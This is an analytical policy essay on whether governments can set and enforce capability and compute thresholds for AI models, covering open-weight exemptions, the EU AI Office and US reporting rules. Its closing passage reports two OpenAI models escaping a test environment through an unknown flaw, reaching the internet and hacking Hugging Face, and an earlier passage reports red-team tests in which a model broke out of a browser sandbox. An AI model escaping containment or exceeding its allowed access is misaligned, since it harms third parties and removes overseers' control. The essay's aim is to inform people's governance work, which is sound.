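# Can governments draw and enforce a line between low- and high-capability AI models?

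## What a line between models asks of a government

Many laws and proposals on artificial intelligence place more requirements on developers once a model passes a certain level of ability. These developers must test the model, report on it, or wait for permission before release, while developers of weaker models have few obligations to the government. Many of the same laws and proposals exempt open-source models that stay below that level.

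Suppose a law contains such an exemption, and a developer plans to publish a new open model on Friday. Somebody has to determine before Friday which side of the line the model falls on. If nobody in government can, the developer decides whether its own model is exempt.

### The terms

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability, in cyberattack or biology for example, above which extra rules apply to a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats any threshold as a simple decision rule in which an official compares some quantity with a set value, and whoever exceeds the value gets more scrutiny. The quantity is hard to choose because a legislator may worry about a model that could help a stranger break into a hospital network, while an official can measure scores on hacking exercises or, less directly, training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used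 to train the model. According to the report, useful thresholds are compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what people can measure.

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable models at a given time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) collects competing definitions and finds no agreement among them. Two of the more workable ones use a one-year cutoff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad suite of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes a model if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months. Under either definition, a model can leave the category without changing, because its competitors have improved. An official applying either one therefore needs current scores for the whole field as well as for the model being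 assessed.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run it. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users can reach the model only through a service run by the developer or a licensed host. This difference affects enforcement. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an economic analysis of release decisions, a host can monitor use, cut off a customer or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall copied weights, and users who hold them can alter the safeguards directly.

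Regulatory capacity, finally, means the technical staff, the access to models and the legal powers that a government needs to apply a rule.

### Three tasks, three resources

An authority that applies a threshold has to classify a model as above or below the line, verify before release that the developer has complied with the rules for that side, and enforce those rules by stopping a release or reversing a breach.

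To enforce the line on the model due out on Friday, a government office needs specialist testers, early access to the weights and the legal power to block publication. If it has the weights two weeks early and can block publication but employs only generalists, it may place the model below the line because the model fails most of a standard set of hacking exercises. A specialist would have given the model a debugger, many attempts and perhaps some further training, which testers call elicitation, and the model would have passed. If the office has specialists and legal power but no weights, it can look for mistakes in the developer's test report but can't find out what the developer failed to try. If it has specialists and the weights but no legal power, it can establish by Wednesday that the model is above the line but can't stop the developer from publishing the weights on Friday.

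A government can also have all three resources without using them together. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, is part of the Commerce Department. In June 2026 the department blocked two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have run tests days earlier, and that its evaluations had little apparent influence on the decision.

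### The official finding of 2024

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the US government on whether to restrict open-weight models. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government actively monitor the models by collecting evidence of their capabilities and possible harms, evaluating that evidence against specified thresholds, and acting when the risks clearly outweigh the benefits.

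The scheme would require the government to maintain leading indicators for every risk on its list, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of responses for when an indicator crossed its threshold. Closed models would provide early warning, since new abilities tended to appear in them first. NTIA called the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it the "policymaking runway." Restrictions work best during that time, because an ability may be impossible to remove from circulation once it has appeared in an open-weight model.

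NTIA then conceded in its 2024 plan that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks and respond to them effectively. It asked for technical specialists with access to models, as well as social scientists and lawyers. It named the Export Administration Act as one possible legal basis for restricting weights but did not otherwise address the question of authority, so it remained unclear whether the government had the legal power to carry out the plan.

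In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that CAISI had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But by November the centre, renamed CAISSI, had $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and was publishing no research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

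### Three kinds of open-source exemption

How much of this a government needs depends on how the exemption is worded, and the wordings differ a good deal.

Exempting every open model demands the least of a government. The White House took roughly this route in August 2026 with its framework for voluntary testing before release. According to Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, the framework applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, and open models from American companies are exempt. To apply the exemption, an official has to establish who made the model and whether its weights are open to the public, but doesn't have to measure what the model can do. This still takes some judgement because openness is a spectrum, as Slater (2026) points out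 in *Supporting Openness & Safety*. The drawback is that an open American model that matched the best closed one at hacking would get no review under the framework.

A government must do far more to enforce a clause that exempts open models below a fixed line. It must measure each model or accept a proxy, as the European Union does with training compute. It must also do this before the model is published, because a later finding has no effect on copies people have already downloaded. A fixed line also becomes outdated. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined the models of concern partly by size, as those with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. NTIA noted that Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and so fell outside the definition, beat the older Llama 2 70B, which fell inside it, on several benchmarks. An exemption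 based on that line would have applied only to the better of the two models.

Other exemptions cover any model no stronger than the best open model already published, so their threshold rises as open models improve. The reasoning is that a second model of equal strength adds little to what everyone can already download. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the risk of an open model should be judged against its available substitutes, and Commey takes up their argument. NTIA also asked about marginal risk, the harm that open release adds.

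This wording requires measuring both the new model and the current best open model, on the same tests and with equal effort to elicit their capabilities. The open model is easy to measure because an office can download it without asking anybody. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* records that CAISSI has assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release as open weights in June 2026. Measuring the new model requires the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand it.

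The authority also has to define "no stronger." Commey observes that one model can substitute for another in finding software flaws but not in carrying out an intrusion unaided. The authority therefore has to compare models ability by ability, and the best open model in biology may not be the best one in code. Mistakes also accumulate under this clause, because if an office wrongly clears a model stronger than any open model before it, that model becomes the new reference point and every later developer may publish up to its level. A stronger open model released abroad raises the line in the same way, even if the domestic regulator would not have allowed it.

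### Developers draw most of the working lines

Very few governments currently set thresholds based on a model's measured capabilities. Most of the thresholds in use belong to developers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework whose capability thresholds trigger stronger controls, while regulators have used training compute as a proxy for capability. The company usually decides whether its own model has reached a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, under which the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy made the final decision.

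OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows some of the work involved. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to be placed at that level.

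Astra went through several rounds of testing between those dates. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that test material may have been included in the model's training, so its staff assembled a new set of 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. In assessments led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine.

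All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, and a government would have struggled to reach the verdict independently. It would have needed the unreleased model, in a less restricted configuration than ordinary customers get, because OpenAI used one to obtain its benchmark results. It would also have needed people able to write new tests within weeks once the old ones became suspect, and the confidence to interpret words such as "many" and "hardened". The definition depends on those words, and no benchmark score settles what they mean.

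OpenAI also had the advantage that Astra is a closed model, so the company could release it while reserving its most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers. The publisher of an open-weight model has to classify it correctly before release, because the publisher can't hold back part of the model afterwards.

### Capacity first, or the mandate first?

Nobody in this debate argues that governments have enough skilled people. The dispute is over the order of things.

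*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes the fullest case for building capacity first. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to spend almost without limit on staff, information and secure testing, so that they can regulate competently if the need becomes clear. This is partly because recruiting scarce experts and designing lawful, flexible powers takes years, and an unprepared government may regulate badly, hurting industry without protecting the public. Badly drawn rules also tend to stay in place. They cite SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 and that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its state-of-the-art R1. Winter and Bullock conclude that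 an agency should write and update the definition of a frontier model, which requires an agency able to do so. NTIA gave similar advice in 2024.

Libertarians object that a government with new regulatory tools will find uses for them. Bullock (2026) concedes that he cannot promise this won't happen.

People who want the mandate first think voluntary arrangements are too weak to rely on in the meantime. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that developers can quit voluntary testing at any time, and that without a statutory process the White House ends up deciding releases case by case. He wants compulsory review before release and a ban on releasing any model that fails. But he also wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, because both review systems he considers depend on it. An essay from the Civitas Institute likewise calls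 for Congress to make vetting mandatory and increase the federal government's capacity to tell models apart.

A variant of this position puts the early burden on developers and outside evaluators while the state catches up. The most developed example is Anthropic's draft federal bill, which the company showed to lawmakers in autumn 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would cover developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most of that test is financial, and officials could apply it without measuring a model's ability. Covered developers would test their models and publish the results, and registered evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. Only that department could seek to stop a model, and it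 would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage.

So the government still needs expertise to enforce the line, because someone from Commerce has to explain to a judge why the evaluators are right and the developer is wrong. Anthropic also has an obvious stake in rules that would bind it and override some state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a related doubt about OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation. The blueprint assumes a private assessment industry that someone would have to build from scratch, and with only about five frontier developers to examine, government testers might be quicker and more independent.

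The two camps agree more than their slogans suggest. Winter and Bullock support reporting duties now, arguing that officials learn to handle sensitive technical information by handling it. That is a good reason to expect some mandates to build capacity, although a duty to receive reports is very different from a power to block a release. The camps still disagree about whether a government should have the power to block releases before it can judge a model for itself.

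Open-weight models make the question harder. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* argues for starting with the largest developers, whose spending is easy enough to observe, and widening the rules when, for instance, somebody releases a capable open-weight model. But somebody must first recognise that the model is capable, and by then its weights are already public. An authority that is still learning can correct a wrong call on a closed model, because the host can withdraw access, but it can't correct one on open weights, because they can't be recalled.

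## Training compute as a stand-in for capability

The first governments to draw a line between AI models based it on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, not on officials' judgment of what a model could do. Models above the line faced extra rules. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the line at 10^26 operations in October 2023. The European Union's AI Act set it at 10^25 in 2024 and presumes that a model above that number poses systemic risk.

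### Why lawmakers counted operations

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) sets out the case for using training compute as a stand-in for capability. Models trained with more data, more parameters and more operations have generally performed better, and researchers have fitted curves, called scaling laws, that roughly predict the improvement. Nobody can train a model without compute, and the amount is an objective number that a developer can estimate before training starts and an outsider can check afterwards. Because large training runs cost millions of dollars, a high line also avoids regulating universities and small companies.

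Using training compute also has a practical advantage, which Caputo (2025) describes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Large training runs need scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, so a regulator can find the relevant companies by tracking those resources. Officials can also count operations without expert testers or a finished model, whereas OpenAI's experts spent weeks testing GPT-6 Astra before they could classify it.

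### The arithmetic for one model

For transformers, the design behind most large language models, the standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token in the training data, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. The formula fits dense models, which use every parameter on every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of its network, so the estimate counts only the parameters in that part.

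The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives both inputs for one of DeepSeek's open-weight models. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the European line and a thirtieth of the American one.

The chip time DeepSeek reports for this stage of training, 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, offers a rough check. If the chips performed 3.3 × 10^24 operations in that time, each averaged about 340 trillion a second, which is a plausible rate for this hardware. To perform 10^25 operations in the same time, they would have had to run about three times as fast. An official with no background in machine learning could do both calculations in an afternoon.

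The estimate also depends on what the official counts. Using all 671 billion parameters would have given about 6 × 10^25, well above the European line. Active parameters are the better choice, since idle ones need no arithmetic, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that mixture-of-experts designs have raised questions about which compute should count. DeepSeek's reported chip hours exclude its earlier research and trial runs, and the calculation leaves out the training of R1, another DeepSeek model that the company used to improve V3's reasoning.

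DeepSeek at least published its inputs, which many leading developers don't. By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI models, had identified 33 models that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4. It rated only nine of those estimates as high-precision. It believed another 22 models were below that threshold but couldn't confidently rule them out.

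Where developers gave too little information, Epoch often estimated training compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the European line. The method also makes a regulator rely on test scores, which the compute figure was meant to avoid. The compute figure is therefore hard to dispute only if the developer discloses the inputs, and a government that wants to obtain it reliably needs the legal power to demand those inputs.

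### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

The Biden administration based its reporting requirement for AI companies on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. In its executive order (Federal Register, 2023), the administration told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, potential "dual-use foundation models."

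Companies had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from attack. They also had to report who held the model weights, how the weights were secured, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, companies had to report whatever they had found on several listed dangers, including help with biological weapons and the discovery of software flaws. Anyone with a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

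The order defined a dual-use foundation model partly by ability, as one that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or could easily be modified to do so. That definition would have been very hard to apply to a model still in training. The order therefore told Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, the threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The biology threshold was a thousand times lower, which implied that a given amount of compute doesn't carry the same risk in every field.

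For clusters, the interim line was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size would take just under 12 days to complete a training run of 10^26 operations at full theoretical speed, or about five weeks at a third of that speed.

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would have required quarterly reports, including plans for the following six months. A company that no longer met the conditions would have had to file seven reports confirming that nothing had changed before it could stop. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the proposal kept the 10^26 threshold, and the bureau would have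 sent follow-up questions after each notification.

The bureau confirmed that it had collected information through the survey, but the companies' answers are much harder to establish because the Defense Production Act protects such filings as confidential. The permanent rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

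A month later, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10^26 FLOP (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). By that estimate, no publicly known model exceeded the threshold while the order was in force, although companies may have had to report runs that were planned or under way.

The duty also required developers only to inform the government. Officials could classify models using the developers' figures, but they would have relied on the developers' own tests for everything else, and the reporting provisions gave them no power to stop a release.

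### How ability grows without the count

The case for counting operations depends on a stable link between compute and ability. Developers have found several ways to weaken it since 2023.

Pretraining is the long stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Post-training then refines the model, for example by rewarding it for solving problems correctly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, new techniques for training models to reason made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch estimates, from limited data, that a developer could use them to cut pretraining compute tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a developer who spends $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training gets the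 performance that once required $200 million and $2 million.

According to Epoch, GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Ranking the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order. Epoch's comparison covers only the final training runs. OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 overall, including experiments, but the American and European thresholds apply to the training of a model, not to a company's whole research programme.

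The problem may be partly temporary. Epoch expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training compute was growing too fast to remain a small share of the total. Once its share is large, a limit on total training compute will account for it, but a separate limit for modified models can easily miss it. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a fine-tuned version of a large model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, about nine times what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

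Compute used after training is harder to count. A model often does better if it reasons for longer or tries many answers, and both take more operations each time someone uses it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in one that works longer on each problem. The figures are illustrative, but they show why a threshold based on training compute can miss the second model. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't know how much compute users will use to run it.

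Developers can also use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a stronger one. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen3-235B, which has nearly 30 times as many parameters. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the small model scored 86% and the large one 85.7%. The paper puts the difference in training compute at nearly 60,000 times, but that ratio appears to leave out the pretraining of the small model's base, so it greatly overstates the difference. One mathematics test is also weak evidence of ability in cyberattacks or biology. The small model's score is still a problem for a line based on training compute, because much of the model's ability came from a stronger model whose training compute no one would normally add to its total. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025),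 which estimates how capability relates to compute, drops distilled models from its data for this reason.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of about five each year when progress is measured against Meta's LLaMA models, with a 95% confidence interval of two to ten. Measured against LLaMA 2, the estimate is four and the interval is one to ten, where one would mean no progress. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates for this yearly factor ranging from 3 to 60.

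To keep the European line at the same level of ability from mid-2024 to mid-2026, a regulator would have had to lower it from 10^25 to about 10^24 at the slow rate, or to about 3 × 10^21 at the fast rate. *The Closing Window* warns that as the compute needed for a given level of ability falls, developers will be able to train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough, compute-based rules would probably stop working.

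The regulator's workload, by contrast, is a reason to raise the threshold. Developers keep building larger models, and Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and over 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch concluded that regulators would have to handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would keep the work manageable but miss more of the efficient models, and lowering it to catch them would leave regulators with far more models to examine.

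### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept many of these limits. Pistillo and colleagues say that training compute doesn't track every risk and isn't a precise indicator of harm. They want governments to treat a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and to have a way of updating it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) likewise says that thresholds can serve as an initial filter. Ansari thinks training thresholds leave a large gap but would still keep them to find models that deserve a closer look.

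Testing models that cross the compute line is a good answer to the complaint that the line catches harmless ones. If a weak model took 10^26 operations to train, testers can examine it and let the developer carry on, though this takes some time and money.

Using a compute threshold to select models for testing works much less well for capable models below the threshold, because they are not selected. By DeepSeek's own evaluations, its open model V3 performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are closed. Epoch AI estimates that training those two models took 3.8 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 operations, about eleven times as many as V3. These estimates are rough because Epoch inferred them largely from benchmark scores. If they are even close, a threshold of 10^25 would have sent both closed models for testing but not V3. An exemption for open models below that threshold would also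 have covered V3.

A government could lower the filter to avoid such misses. But in the spring of 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and someone would have to choose which to test and then test them.

Executive Order 14110 left the testing to the companies. In Europe, the AI Office doesn't have enough staff to evaluate every general-purpose model for systemic risk, so Caputo expects the compute figure to become the actual cutoff, although in law it is only a presumption. The American testing centre would face a similar shortage. Epoch's median projection implies roughly 20 new models above 10^26 FLOP during 2026. If the centre spent its entire $10 million a year on testing them, it would have about $500,000 for each.

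Lawmakers chose compute partly because they could apply it without many specialists. Using compute only as a filter for deciding which models to test gives up most of that advantage. A filter can reduce the number of tests, but each remaining test takes as much skill as before, and so does deciding when to move the line. *Training Compute Thresholds* discusses an alternative called effective compute, which adjusts the raw count for better algorithms. Officials would then need a reliable figure for algorithmic progress, and published estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

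### Proposals to govern inference

Some recent work is about extending oversight to inference, the running of a trained model. Caputo suggested in 2025 that regulators monitor inference compute as well as data and algorithmic advances, and that governments build up their regulatory capacity. A September 2026 paper by Ansari assesses 20 possible mechanisms for monitoring use, verifying what a company is running and enforcing rules.

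Much of this work would fall to cloud companies, which already run models for customers. They could check customers' identities and keep records, as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules. This is harder for inference than for training, because a training run involves a large customer and a long job, whereas a model service receives huge numbers of small requests, many generated by software. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy in a way that recording a training run doesn't.

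Ansari finds that 15 of the 20 mechanisms already have some commercial technology in production, but this does not show whether a government could rely on them. The ratings assume a cooperative company and a user of low or medium skill, and none of the mechanisms is adequate against a state running the model itself. The ratings are also largely one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

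Another approach is to build the checks into the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design called FlexHEG, which would record a chip's operations so that its owner could prove the chip had not run certain computations. The design is at an early stage, and the paper finds no comprehensive framework yet for governing inference compute.

Open-weight models are the hardest case for all these schemes, because no cloud company has records of a model that someone runs at home. Ansari treats such use as a limit on what his ratings cover. This limit may be large, since Epoch AI expects any frontier capability to become widely available without restrictions in less than a year, including in open models that run on a personal computer.

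## The European Union: legal powers and a small AI Office

The European Union pairs its compute threshold with legal powers over the models that cross it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models and test the models itself. In serious cases, it can require a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. When those powers took effect, 71 people worked in the two units responsible for most of this work.

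### How a model enters the top category

The AI Act reserves its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a model belongs in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which officials assess with benchmarks and other technical tools, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the category as the most advanced models at a given time, plus others with an equivalent impact. The legal test therefore measures ability, and the standard rises as the best models improve.

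The 10^25 FLOP threshold only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. A model below the threshold can still qualify if somebody shows that it has those capabilities. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and must do so when the state of the art requires it. The threshold was still 10^25 at the end of July 2026, despite two years of progress in algorithms.

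Developers start the procedure themselves. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test or of learning that it will. Developers allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the line, according to a recital to the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Office can therefore learn about a large model before there is a finished version to evaluate.

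The developer may argue in its notification that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. The developer has to produce the evidence, which suits an office with few testers.

If a capable model falls below the line and its developer doesn't notify the Commission, it is up to the Commission to act. It can designate the model using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, and benchmark results, including how autonomously the model works. Another criterion is reach, which the annex presumes to be high once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Officials could gather several of these figures without testing the model. But user counts are a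 poor measure of reach for open-weight models, because the publisher has no register of the people who run the model on their own machines.

The Commission can also act on a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. Alerts could be a good way to find a strong open-weight model that took little compute to train, because panel members can download and test it without anyone's permission, though only after its developer has published it.

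### What the open-source exemption lifts

The Act gives every developer of a general-purpose model some basic duties. The exemption frees a developer from maintaining technical documentation for the authorities and from preparing information for companies that build products on the model. An exempt developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Exempt open model | Any systemic-risk model |
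|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Risk assessment, testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

*Article 53.2*, reproduced on myctrl.tools, sets two conditions for the open-source exemption. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that restrict use above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences would probably fail on the last point, because they require companies with more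 than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

The documentation exemption for published models ends once a model presents systemic risk. Waiving the paperwork is reasonable because publishing a model reveals much of what the documentation would have contained. But publication doesn't make the model less useful to an attacker, so it doesn't excuse the developer from testing for dangerous abilities or reducing the risks.

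For example, DeepSeek released an updated version of its V3 model in March 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, modify and redistribute it. Pretraining the original V3 took only about a third of 10^25 FLOP, and later training is unlikely to have used the remaining two-thirds, so the presumption almost certainly doesn't apply. Unless the Commission designates the model, DeepSeek has to produce only the copyright policy and the training summary. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication.

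The capability test might have led to a different result in 2024, when V3 roughly matched two closed models that Epoch AI places above the compute line. If the Commission had considered those models among the most advanced, it could have argued for treating V3 the same way, but it would have needed its own test results or enough confidence in DeepSeek's. That argument is weaker now because newer models have overtaken V3.

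### Requests, evaluations and recalls

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) details the three escalating stages of the Office's powers over developers. Article 91 lets the Office demand technical documentation, reports on models and other evidence of compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model. Article 93 lets it require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

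According to RGPD's *Article 92*, the Office must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, before evaluating a model. It can then evaluate the model to check compliance if the documents it has obtained are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. The European Commission's *Article 92* adds that the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work and request access through an API (the interface by which other software uses a hosted model) or by other means, including source code.

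The Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer before requesting access or corrective measures. If the developer offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to how the Commission settles competition cases.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 of the Act as adopted in 2024 applies the same limit to ignoring a request or refusing access. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* also gives this limit, but Christoph gives a lower one of 1% or €7.5 million. Under the lower limit, a company might ignore requests to hide a breach, because the fine for doing so could be smaller than the fine for the breach.

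Under the Act, a developer must notify the Commission and assess its model's risks, but it can then release the model without waiting for approval. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October 2026 that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. If a developer released such a system anyway, the Office would have to find a breach or a serious systemic risk before it could act under Article 93.

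### The people who apply the rules

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The figures come from Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. She said most of the safety staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

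Other counts are slightly lower. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gave a combined 71 for that unit and the one responsible for regulation and compliance. The evaluation unit had about one person for each model that Epoch AI had placed above the European line by mid-2025, not counting later releases.

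The Commission expects about 40 more posts to open in the two units in 2027. If it fills all of them and nobody leaves, the units will have about 111 people. Pour Demain, a think tank, has called for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the two units. In May 2026 he and four colleagues from across the political groups warned the Commission that the Office's resources were not growing in line with its tasks.

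Low pay is only one reason the AI Office has struggled to hire technical staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written in autumn 2025, found recent job postings offering lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. Technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million a year. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff must also be EU citizens, which excludes many people who know how to test frontier models, and the Office faced pressure to balance nationalities.

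The Office has still attracted some well-qualified people, including researchers from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, but it has been slower to fill its senior posts. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant the following autumn. By the end of July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford.

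The scientific panel first met only shortly before the enforcement powers took effect. Its members can advise on evaluations or carry them out, and the Office also uses external evaluators. All of them still need access to the models, and The Next Web reported that the Office and its evaluators had struggled to get it for some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic did offer Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which supports the Commission. Since August the Office has been able to demand access for an evaluation rather than wait for companies to offer it, but it still needs people who can use that access well.

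### The Hugging Face attack as a test

In July 2026, about three weeks before the Office gained its powers, two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke out of a test environment. According to The Next Web, they exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish open models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that more than 700 AI agents were involved.

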